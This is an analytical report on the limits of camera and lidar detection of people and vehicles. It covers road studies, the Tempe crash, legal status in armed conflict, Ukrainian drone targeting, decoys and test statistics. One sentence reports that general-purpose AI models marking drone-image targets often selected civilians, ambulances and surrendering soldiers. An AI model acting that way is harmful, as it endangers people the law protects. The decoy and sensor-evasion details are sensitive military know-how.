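The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li, Chen and colleagues found no significant average difference, but the average is hard to interpret because four of their eight detectors missed more than 40% of people in the only dataset with skin-tone labels. The other four missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, and for three the difference was statistically significant. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people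 in low light. In Li, Chen and colleagues' tests, the detectors missed women and men almost equally often by day, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture using nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, eight camera detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, was hidden, compared with 12 points higher for the upper body and 5 for the head. A person behind a low wall is therefore hard for both cameras and lidars to detect.

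The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were straight and close together (by 7 points), when their elbows were straight (by 5), and when the camera saw them from the side. These gaps remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them. Unfamiliarity with the poses does not fully explain them either, because straight elbows were three times as common in the images as bent ones.

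Wheelchairs, canes and walkers change a person's outline. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau recorded volunteers outdoors and tested seven camera detectors on nine categories, including a person in a wheelchair and the person pushing it. Tests like this are needed because the nuScenes detection task leaves out wheelchairs.

### Which people lidar detectors miss

Lidar detectors have different weaknesses from camera detectors. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) compared three camera and three lidar detectors on nuScenes pedestrians in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*. They set each detector's threshold to balance misses against false alarms, and counted a detection as correct if it was within 2 m of the person. The camera detectors found 52% to 57% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors 63% to 85%. The best lidar detector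 still missed 15% of people, and 18% of its detections were false.

Distance and cover affected the cameras most. The lidar detectors were more sensitive to posture and movement, and they missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. A plausible reason is that combining scans stretches a moving person into a trail, which makes them easier to tell from a post. The study found statistical associations rather than causes, and the three lidar detectors differed from each other.

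Kuznietsov and colleagues also found that weather had little effect, but that result does not apply to severe weather, because visibility in their data never fell below 6.3 km and rain never exceeded 3.4 mm an hour.

The studies of age and skin tone above used cameras, and comparable lidar studies are hard to find. Children are probably harder to recognise with lidar too, because they are smaller. A child 1.10 m tall and 35 cm wide would return about 12 points at 20 m, fewer than half as many as an adult. The effect of skin tone can't be calculated in a similar way, partly because clothes cover most of the body and their visible colour does not determine how well they reflect infrared light.

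### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, radars and cameras, and the system reported no sensor failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its 2019 accident report, reconstructed how the system classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
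|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle, from radar | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object, from lidar | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
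| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software did not use her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow that lane. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

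The system made its first detection when the car was more than 100 m away, travelling at 71 km/h. Under the system's own braking limits, the car needed about 40 m to stop. It was still nearly 50 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the crash.

When the system finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, so the system only began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit the woman.

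The software had not recognised her, although the sensors had detected her, but it could have avoided the crash without recognising her. Between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact, someone walking at an ordinary pace would have moved about 3.5 m across the road, which is enough to predict a crossing without knowing what the object is. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

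### From detecting a person to judging their legal status

A car can brake for an object without identifying it, but an attack on a person involves four judgements: that something is there, that it is a person, that the person is carrying a certain object, and that the law permits an attack on them.

Lidar gives strong evidence at close range that something is there, because a cluster of points above the ground usually comes from a solid surface. An absence of points is much weaker evidence that the space is empty, because a person lying down can fit between two beams.

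Size, shape, movement and body heat can all support the judgement that an object is a person. This judgement becomes less reliable with distance, cover and unusual postures, and a mannequin can have the same shape as a person.

**The person is carrying a certain object.** A rifle 90 cm long and 6 cm thick, seen side-on at 30 m, fills about 34 by 2 pixels in the nuScenes front camera. The lidar in the earlier calculation would place less than one point on it on average. A spade handle, a crutch or a camera tripod can look similar. Lidar can also merge an object with the person holding it. In *LidarGait* (2022), which identifies people by how they walk, carried umbrellas became part of the person's outline and reduced accuracy. Better equipment, such as a longer lens, can partly solve this problem by providing more detail.

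Better images alone cannot establish whether the law permits an attack on a person. The law of armed conflict generally allows attacks on members of the opposing armed forces, but it protects their medical personnel and anyone who has surrendered or is incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided that they do not fight or try to escape. It also protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. Whether an attack is lawful can therefore depend on a person's allegiance, intentions and earlier actions, which cameras and lidar do not measure.

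A person's status can change quickly, as when they surrender by raising their hands, dropping a weapon, waving a cloth or calling out. At 20 m, the lidar would place about two points on each raised arm. A camera can show the gesture more clearly, but a person may also raise their arms to signal to someone, and a person with an injured arm may be unable to raise it. A single image may also miss what happened just before, such as the person throwing away a weapon.

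Injury is difficult to recognise because a wounded soldier, a sleeping civilian and a soldier aiming a rifle from the ground may all lie in the same position. A thermal camera can show that a body is warm, but not whether the person can still fight. Lack of movement is also ambiguous, since a healthy soldier may lie still to hide.

The object a person carries does not determine their legal status either. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect animals, and a police officer may carry one at work, but being armed does not by itself mean they are taking part in the fighting. A soldier without a visible weapon may still be a lawful target. A detector that identifies every rifle correctly could therefore still select the wrong people.

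Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that current general-purpose AI models marking targets in drone images, most of them generated, often wrongly selected civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers.

Some military lawyers argue that a machine does not always need to determine legal status itself. In their view, a commander can make that judgement by establishing beforehand what a narrow, observable cue means in a particular place and time, and the machine then only has to recognise the cue. For instance, if reliable information shows that only enemy forces are in a remote area, detecting a tank there may be enough. The argument depends on the commander's information staying correct until the weapon strikes.

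The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a person's legal status depends on context and behaviour, both of which can change quickly. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It recommended strict limits on other autonomous weapons, including allowing them to target only objects that are military by nature.

The two positions are closest on objects such as tanks and radars, whose military character is often visible and seldom changes within seconds. They conflict most over people, because someone may surrender or be wounded before the weapon strikes, even if everyone in the area was a lawful target when the commander approved the attack. The original cue, such as a human shape in a certain place, would still be there. To spare that person, the machine would have to recognise the surrender or injury, or someone would have to be watching and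 able to stop the attack.

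## What changes on a battlefield

As far as public accounts show, most drones that recognise targets in current wars use only cameras. Most reports from the front are therefore about machines without lidar, and few armies have used the camera-lidar fusion studied on roads to aim a weapon.

### Which sensors weapons carry

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, is one of the most detailed public accounts of drones in Ukraine. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and US manufacturers for the report. The targeting modules in its case studies work from video. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for $50 to $100 that consists of a camera and a small computer board with software, and fits where an attack drone's front camera usually sits. A competing module, ZIR,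 pairs a digital camera with a computer and is about the size of a bar of soap.

Reconnaissance drones often add a thermal camera. On Skydio's X10D, operators use it to judge whether a vehicle has run recently or stands abandoned.

Without a lidar, software has to estimate distance from camera images. The X10D builds a 3D map of its surroundings from six wide-angle cameras. A Swedish system described in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) infers a vehicle's distance from the vehicle's known size.

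Scaleout, which makes the software, reports errors of 0.5% to 5% in single frames, and of 1 to 2 m after averaging many frames. But averaging reduces only random errors. If the software assumes that a 6 m vehicle is 7 m long, it will estimate the vehicle's distance as 350 m in every frame when the true distance is 300 m. Lidar would avoid this error if the vehicle were within its range, because it measures distance without assuming the vehicle's size.

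Some weapons use no images. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on enemy radar signals. Many guided munitions use a laser but not lidar. A laser-guided bomb, for example, steers towards a spot of light that a separate laser puts on the target, and does not measure a point cloud.

Lidar is more common in machines that have to navigate terrain. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has used it with cameras in RACER, a programme on fast off-road driving. Survey drones use it to map the ground under trees. A few developers have also tried it in weapons. From the 1990s, the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin worked on LOCAAS, a small munition with a laser seeker meant to recognise vehicles by their 3D shape, but it never entered service.

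Self-driving ground vehicles are still unusual in Ukraine. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without any infantry, but people steered them remotely, according to CSIS.

### What a lidar costs in war

Mass-produced car lidars now cost a few hundred dollars, which is little for a car but several times the price of The Fourth Law's whole module. The lidar is also destroyed when a drone explodes on its target. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024, so putting a $200 lidar on each would have cost over $300 million.

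The 32-beam lidar on the nuScenes cars weighs about 1 kg and draws about 12 watts. The power matters little to a quadcopter, which needs hundreds of watts to stay in the air, but a kilogram is a large part of what a small drone can lift. Lighter lidars usually have a shorter range or a narrower field of view.

Lidar's short range is a further problem. CSIS reports that drone software now recognises targets at an average of 1 km in combat, and at up to 2 km in the best conditions. The nuScenes lidar is rated to about 100 m. Even if its pulses reached 1 km, its beams would be 23 m apart vertically at that distance, so a tank could fit between them. Long-range lidars do better, but they are seldom cheap or light.

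A lidar also emits light that an opponent can detect. The lidar gets back only the small part of each pulse that an object scatters towards it, while an observer in the beam receives the light directly. If both have lenses of the same size and the air is clear,

direct light / returned light = πR² / (ρ × S)

Here R is the distance from the lidar to the object, ρ is the object's reflectivity, and S is the cross-sectional area of the beam at the observer. If a person in dark clothing (reflectivity 10%) is 50 m from the lidar and an observer is 1 km away, where the beam is 3 m wide, the observer's lens receives about 11,000 times as much light as the lidar gets back from the person.

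However, an observer has to be in a beam to detect the lidar. With beams 3 m wide and 23 m apart, most people 1 km away would be between two beams at any moment, though a vehicle pitching on rough ground sweeps its beams up and down. Ordinary silicon camera chips respond to the 905 nm light of many car lidars unless a filter blocks it. They do not respond to 1,550 nm light, but an army can buy detectors that do.

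CSIS reports that Ukraine keeps many of its radars off until a network of microphones detects an approaching drone or missile, because radar signals might invite an attack. There is little public information on whether armies search for lidar light in the same way. A machine could reduce the risk of detection by switching its lidar on only briefly, but fused detectors such as BEVFusion and TransFusion found almost nothing without lidar data, so they would be almost useless while the lidar was off.

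Thermal cameras avoid this problem because they emit no light or radio signal, so they are a natural choice of second sensor in war.

### From city streets to a front line

Any detector trained on road data would face a severe distribution shift in combat. A milder shift affected camera-based models in Ukraine. CSIS reports that in 2022 a volunteer team, which later joined the defence ministry, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads to follow Russian columns. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely along those roads and the models became much less useful, even though the army, the country and much of the equipment were the same. The team turned to drone footage, in which angle, resolution and object size varied far more.

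A detector from a self-driving car would have to cope with more changes at once on a battlefield. The effects below follow from how the sensors work, and few measurements of them have been published.

| Change | Effect on camera evidence | Effect on lidar evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No lanes, crossings or maps | fewer clues to where people are likely to be | no stored map to compare with the scan |
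| View from directly above | head and shoulders instead of a full outline | returns from about a sixth of a standing person's frontal area |
| Rubble | broken shapes and many partial outlines | no flat ground for a person to stand out from |
| Burning vehicle | flames and smoke cover the outline | false points from smoke, and fewer points on the vehicle |
| Wrecked vehicle | may still look usable | may keep most of its shape |

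Wrecks are a particular problem because a detector can correctly recognise a tank that there is no longer any reason to attack. A thermal camera may help, since a wreck that has cooled gives off no engine heat, but an intact tank that has stood still all night gives off none either.

Collecting more data is the usual remedy, but it is harder in war. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of pedestrians from many angles are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Armies may have plenty of overhead images but few of any other kind. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images, which may leave out whatever their makers did not think of.

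Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that a company called Enabled Intelligence will train drones on 500,000 hours of real footage from Ukraine. Most training methods need labels. If annotators took one frame a minute and spent 30 seconds on each, they would need 250,000 hours, or well over a century of full-time work for one person. Software can do part of this, but people still have to check its labels against a reference. Ordinary video also contains no lidar measurements, so a network cannot learn from it how to combine camera and lidar data.

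The Ukrainian ministry's team wrote common labelling rules and keeps a separate set of images for testing. For a given type of tank, this set includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. Testing on it is better than testing on random frames from the training footage, but it covers only tricks that the team has already seen. Conditions at the front also keep changing. The makers of Zvook, Ukraine's microphone network, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new kind of drone to train their software to recognise it.

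More data does not help a detector much in telling the two sides' vehicles apart when both use the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72 tanks and BMP-2 infantry vehicles, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A detector may identify the type correctly every time and still give no evidence of which side the vehicle belongs to. Painted markings can help, but mud can cover them and an opponent can copy them. ZIR's list of target types also includes civilian cars and minivans, which both soldiers and civilians drive.

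### Two failures that people often cite

The first example comes from the US Air Force. In December 2021, Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. On data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25%, while its confidence was 90%.

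If those scores had matched the program's accuracy, about 10 in 100 of its answers would have been wrong, but about 75 were. A confidence threshold would have removed few of these errors, because the program gave its wrong answers high scores too. Simpson attributed this to the training data.

All public accounts of this case seem to come from one general's remarks, with no test report, number of images or definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can tell which caused the failure. Later accounts have also exaggerated the result. Military Times describes it as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson spoke only of data from a second sensor. The case is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often it does.

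Adding a lidar might have helped with the change of angle, since software can rotate a 3D shape. But a lidar looking straight down measures mostly top surfaces, so its data would still lack the parts that a detector trained on side views had learned to recognise.

The second story comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which draws on an account from Phil Root of DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the main passages. For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot carrying the system without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

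Root managed the programme, Squad X, so this is a first-hand account, but he gave it years afterwards and no published test report supports it. DARPA (2019) confirms his role and that the programme held field tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms in California, but does not mention the evasion. Twentynine Palms is in the Mojave Desert, where fir trees are rare, so the contest probably took place elsewhere. Scharre's account also does not specify which sensors the robot used, what threshold its operators set, or how often it detected people who simply walked up to it.

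Scharre warned in 2023 that the result did not represent that year's technology, and detectors have improved a great deal since. The failure is still instructive because the system had learned from people walking, and the Marines stopped looking like people walking. A lidar could have measured a box moving steadily towards the robot. That would have been enough reason for a sentry to raise an alarm, but a weak reason to shoot, because the lidar would not have shown that there were Marines inside.

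### Camouflage, decoys, smoke and dazzle

The Marines used improvised camouflage, but armies use many other methods to mislead sensors, and each removes or imitates particular cues. A second sensor helps only if it measures something the method leaves unchanged.

| Method | Effect | Does lidar help a camera? | Does a thermal camera help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage paint | removes contrast in colour and brightness | yes, if enough pulses land on the object | yes, if the object is warmer or cooler than its surroundings |
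| Nets and branches | break up the outline and cover the surface | partly, if pulses pass through gaps | partly, because covers also block heat |
| Inflatable or wooden decoy | imitates shape and colour | little, because the decoy has a real 3D shape | yes, unless the decoy contains a heater |
| Smoke | removes contrast and laser returns | little | depends on the smoke |
| Laser dazzle | floods the camera with light | yes, unless the laser also affects the lidar | usually, because it works at much longer wavelengths |

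Decoys are the worst case for camera-lidar fusion. A full-size inflatable tank looks like a tank in the image and has roughly the shape of one in the point cloud. Because the data from both sensors match a tank, a fused detector may give the decoy a higher score than a detector using either sensor alone. Unlike the engineered patterns and false laser pulses described earlier, a decoy only has to resemble the real object, so making one requires no knowledge of the network.

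The number of decoys matters as well as their quality. Suppose a detector finds 8 of 10 real vehicles and raises one false alarm, so 8 of its 9 reports are correct. The opponent then adds 20 decoys, and the detector accepts half of them. Now only 8 of its 19 reports (42%) are correct, although the detector and its miss rate have not changed.

Dazzle is easier to notice than a decoy because a saturated camera image looks abnormal. The lidar may keep working, as it does in glare, but a laser at the lidar's wavelength could blind it too. A machine that loses only its camera can still detect an object, but has much less evidence of what it is.

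CSIS is inconsistent on how well current software handles decoys. In its summary, CSIS says AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. In its chapter on target recognition, it lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the main unsolved problems and says they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims can be true of different decoys, but CSIS gives no measured rate of success or failure. It also reports that the software needs frequent retraining, which suggests that any advantage over a new decoy is temporary.

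### Hit rates in Ukraine

In the most widely quoted figures from the war, CSIS reports that autonomous guidance over the last part of the flight raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) summarised this as a "three- or four-fold" improvement, but that holds only if the starting rate is near 20%. A rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. CSIS also reports that very skilled pilots reach 30–50% without such guidance. Compared with their rate, the improvement is 1.4-fold to 2.7-fold.

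Some of this evidence comes from companies that sell the equipment. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20% to 80%. His figure is close to the one from CSIS but doesn't independently confirm it, because CSIS interviewed him too. Neither account describes a comparison of similar pilots attacking similar targets with and without the module.

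Even if the figures are right, they measure how often drones hit the targets pilots chose, not how well software recognises targets. The pilot finds the target and locks on to it, and the software then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it. Much of the benefit comes from the drone continuing to fly when jamming cuts its radio link. If a pilot mistook a farmer's van for an army van and the drone hit it, the strike could count as a success. A hit rate therefore can't be used to estimate a detector's miss rate or false alarm rate, or how often strikes kill the wrong person.

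Independent evidence on earlier systems is less favourable. In early 2024, Breaking Defense reported that neither side's AI drones had made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. It also cited an analysis suggesting that Russian forces had switched off the AI guidance on the Lancet, an attack drone whose makers had advertised that it could identify targets by itself.

AI guidance has spread quickly since then. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. According to the newsletter Trench Art, small attack drones began receiving it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

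Weapons that choose targets without a person are much less widespread. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes the current state as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and guidance over the last stretch to the target. A drone pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites Russian developers who say their Tyuvik drones strike by themselves once operators have picked the targets. The Ukrainian companies that spoke to Military Times all said they leave the final decision to a person, partly to protect civilians.

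Figures for recognition itself are rarer. Maven is the US military's software for finding objects in images. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The data are old enough that the current software may do much better. The percentages also don't separate objects Maven missed from objects it mislabelled.

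### Trials in 2024 and 2026

CSIS describes a 2024 trial of the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the US company Shield AI. The drone first flew at a test range with seven powerful jammers running. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 km into contested territory, where it located a battery of Russian-made Buk anti-aircraft missiles and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. Although this was a combat mission, it mainly tested the drone's navigation and communication under jamming. CSIS's account comes from conversations with the manufacturer, whose engineers supported the flight.

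On 13 January 2026, the company Auterion held a live-fire test at a US military range in Florida. According to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, one operator directed three armed drones that hit three separate targets at the same time. The event tested whether one person could control several drones at once, and three hits on a range are little evidence of how well the software recognises people or objects.

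A Swedish trial came closer to testing the choice of target. It made news in September 2026, but InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the press coverage, dates it to January. A small drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits beforehand, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the system relied on a map they had drawn. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene.

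Scaleout, whose software flew the drone, published its own account in February of a strike demonstration at Karlskoga. It was probably the same event, although Scaleout names a different model of drone and lists different targets: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The drone had a camera but no sensor that measures distance. Scaleout reports that the temperature was −18 °C and that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models".

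The drone's software scored each detection with a weighted formula, using criteria that people can set for each mission, and chose the one with the highest score. Neither account mentions civilians, decoys or friendly vehicles among the objects on the range, so the drone may have had no unlawful target to choose by mistake. InternetUA reports that the radio link stayed up throughout, so the trial did not test what happens when jamming cuts off the standby pilot.

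Neither account gives the number of flights, missed targets or wrong choices. Independent evidence is also lacking. InternetUA reports that BAE Systems Bofors, the arms company that held the three-day event, did not mention the hit in its press release.

Finding a lost target again may be the most doubtful step. Scaleout's software stores the target's last position, flies the drone there and resumes the pursuit once a detection passes a confidence threshold. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 100 m in ten seconds, and by then another of the same type may be nearer to the stored position. Scaleout reports that the drone maintained a stable pursuit when detections dropped out, but does not say whether anyone checked that it had found the same vehicle again.

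## How much reliability a test can demonstrate

In Auterion's test in Florida, three drones hit three targets. Even if the three attacks are treated as independent trials, a system that fails 63% of the time would still hit all three targets in about one test in 20. Calculating how much a longer test would show requires first defining precisely what counts as an error.

### From a benchmark score to an error rate

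Anyone deciding whether to use a detector needs to know how often it makes a particular harmful error, in particular conditions, per decision. For a car, a complete claim might be that on wet roads at night, with a threshold of 0.3, it fails to report a pedestrian in time to brake in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define such a rate as the probability of failure in a scenario picked at random from those the machine will meet:

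error rate = sum over all scenarios of (1 if the system fails, 0 if not) × (how often the scenario occurs)

Mean average precision (mAP) does not give this number. It averages over many thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses one, and it is not a rate per encounter, per hour or per any other unit of exposure. It also depends on the mix of conditions in the test data.

A detector's measured reliability can depend on whether the test counts frames or people. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of people, counted frame by frame. The first occasionally misses each person for a single frame, and a tracker fills the gaps. The second detects the same 19 people out of 20 in every frame and never detects the other one. With the same false alarms, the two could have the same mAP, even though the second misses 5% of people entirely.

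### What a clean test shows

If a system has an error rate of p, its chance of passing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. Each error during the test raises the number:

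| Errors observed | Upper limit on the error rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

The 95% means that a system with an error rate above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this system has a 95% probability of being safe. This holds only if the developer reports every attempt. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, a developer who runs the test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

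Dividing errors by trials gives an estimated error rate of zero after a test with no errors, which is too optimistic. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common alternative, which assumes that all error rates are equally likely before the test and estimates the rate as (errors + 1) / (trials + 2). After 30,000 trials with no errors, this gives about one in 30,000. This is a best estimate, so it is lower than the 95% limit of one in 10,000. Both calculations require a constant error rate and independent trials.

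### Why video frames are not independent trials

A lidar that turns 20 times a second produces 30,000 scans in 25 minutes, but far fewer independent trials. If a person sits behind a hedge for a minute and the detector misses them in one scan, it will probably miss them in nearly all 1,200. Those misses are closer to one error than to 1,200, and detecting someone in the open for a minute is likewise closer to one success.

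The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from only 150 scenes. If a detector made no error of some kind in the whole set, counting frames would put the upper limit at about one in 2,000, while counting scenes would put it at one in 50. The truth usually lies between the two. A rough formula for the number of independent trials that the frames are worth is

effective trials = frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

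where m is the number of frames per scene and r is the correlation between errors in the same scene. With 40 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,019 frames are worth about 290 trials.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much it matters whether a test counts frames or whole recordings. They ran groups of PointPillars lidar detectors on KITTI and nuScenes and discarded detections on which the networks in a group disagreed too much. They then tested whether a disagreement cut-off chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, kept the share of wrong car detections below a limit in another, such as rain. When they counted frames, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. When they counted whole recordings, only five were, all at a lenient limit of 10%.

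By their formula, showing that the share is below 1% takes at least 368 independent recordings in each condition. Their nuScenes test sets had only 9 to 12 rainy scenes each. Even whole scenes may not be fully independent, because some are cut from the same drive and share a car, day and weather.

A detector can also meet a limit on false alarms by reporting almost nothing, so a claim about false alarms means little without the miss rate at the same setting. In the frame counts, the transferred cut-offs that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

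### When both sensors miss

Redundancy could reduce the number of trials needed if a fused system misses a person only when both sensors do, and the two sensors fail independently. Testers could then show a joint miss rate below one in 10,000 by showing that each sensor misses fewer than one person in 100. That takes about 370 trials without a miss for each sensor, instead of 30,000 for the whole system.

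Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, explain how correlated errors remove most of this saving. If each sensor misses a share p of people and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 5%, independence gives 0.25%. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.7%, nearly seven times as much. The better the sensors are, the more the correlation matters:

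| Each sensor misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss with a correlation of 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 7 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 300 times |

Sensors can have correlated errors even when neither affects the other. In a hypothetical example, two sensors each miss 2% of people in clear air and 32% in smoke, one encounter in ten happens in smoke, and the misses are independent within each condition. Each sensor then misses 5% of people overall, but both miss the same person in 1.06% of encounters, about four times the 0.25% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in smoke.

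The comparison of camera and lidar detectors by Cao and colleagues is detailed enough to calculate the correlation:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

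The correlation is 0.31 for pedestrians at all distances, so 0.3 is a realistic value for ordinary streets. However, these miss rates are far above 5% and include slightly misplaced boxes. The correlation could be higher or lower for rarer, more serious misses.

The assumption that the fused system misses a person only when both sensors do is also doubtful. CLOCs, for example, misses anyone for whom its lidar detector proposes no box, even if the camera detects them. A design that merges features can detect a person whom each sensor alone would miss, by combining two signals that are each below the threshold. Software that reports a person whenever either sensor does would satisfy the assumption, but would also pass on both sensors' false alarms.

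*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for a version of this last design, with separate sensing channels that can each guide the car alone. Mud on a camera then leaves another channel working, and a joint failure should be very unlikely. This separation is useful, but it does not make errors independent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts independence as a reasonable assumption for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It says the assumption can fail in other cases, including software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion.

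Testers could try to measure the correlation between the sensors' errors and show that it is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In their experiments, two image networks with different designs and separate training data still had error correlations of about 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.66 on small photographs. The researchers warn that these figures, which come from simple tasks with a single kind of image, do not transfer directly to cameras and lidars.

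### Rare targets and common false alarms

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the objects that the system is looking for are rare. Take a weapon's detector that finds 95% of valid targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of everything else, in a place where one object in 1,000 is a valid target. Among 100,000 objects:

- 100 are valid targets, and the detector reports 95 of them.
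- 99,900 are not, and the detector reports 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. On a test set in which half the objects are targets, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore does not apply to a place with a different mix of objects.

For 90% of alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 9,500. Demonstrating that rate requires testing more than 28,000 independent non-target objects without a single false alarm. These objects would have to include the kinds of people and vehicles that the machine will encounter.

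Requiring the camera and the lidar to agree may be a simpler solution, but it works much less well when their errors are correlated. If each sensor finds 95% of targets, raises false alarms for 1% of other objects, and errs independently, then 90% of the alarms they both raise are correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, only 23% are correct. A shop mannequin, for example, could easily cause both sensors to raise a false alarm.

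Patel and Jung found a related effect in real data. A cut-off chosen in clear weather let through wrong car detections at an average of 9% per frame in clear weather and 17% in rain. The software distinguished correct from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather. But more of the detections were wrong before the cut-off was applied, 42% instead of 33%, and they were spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also came from different places, so rain itself may not be the cause.

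### From RAND's calculation to today's robotaxis

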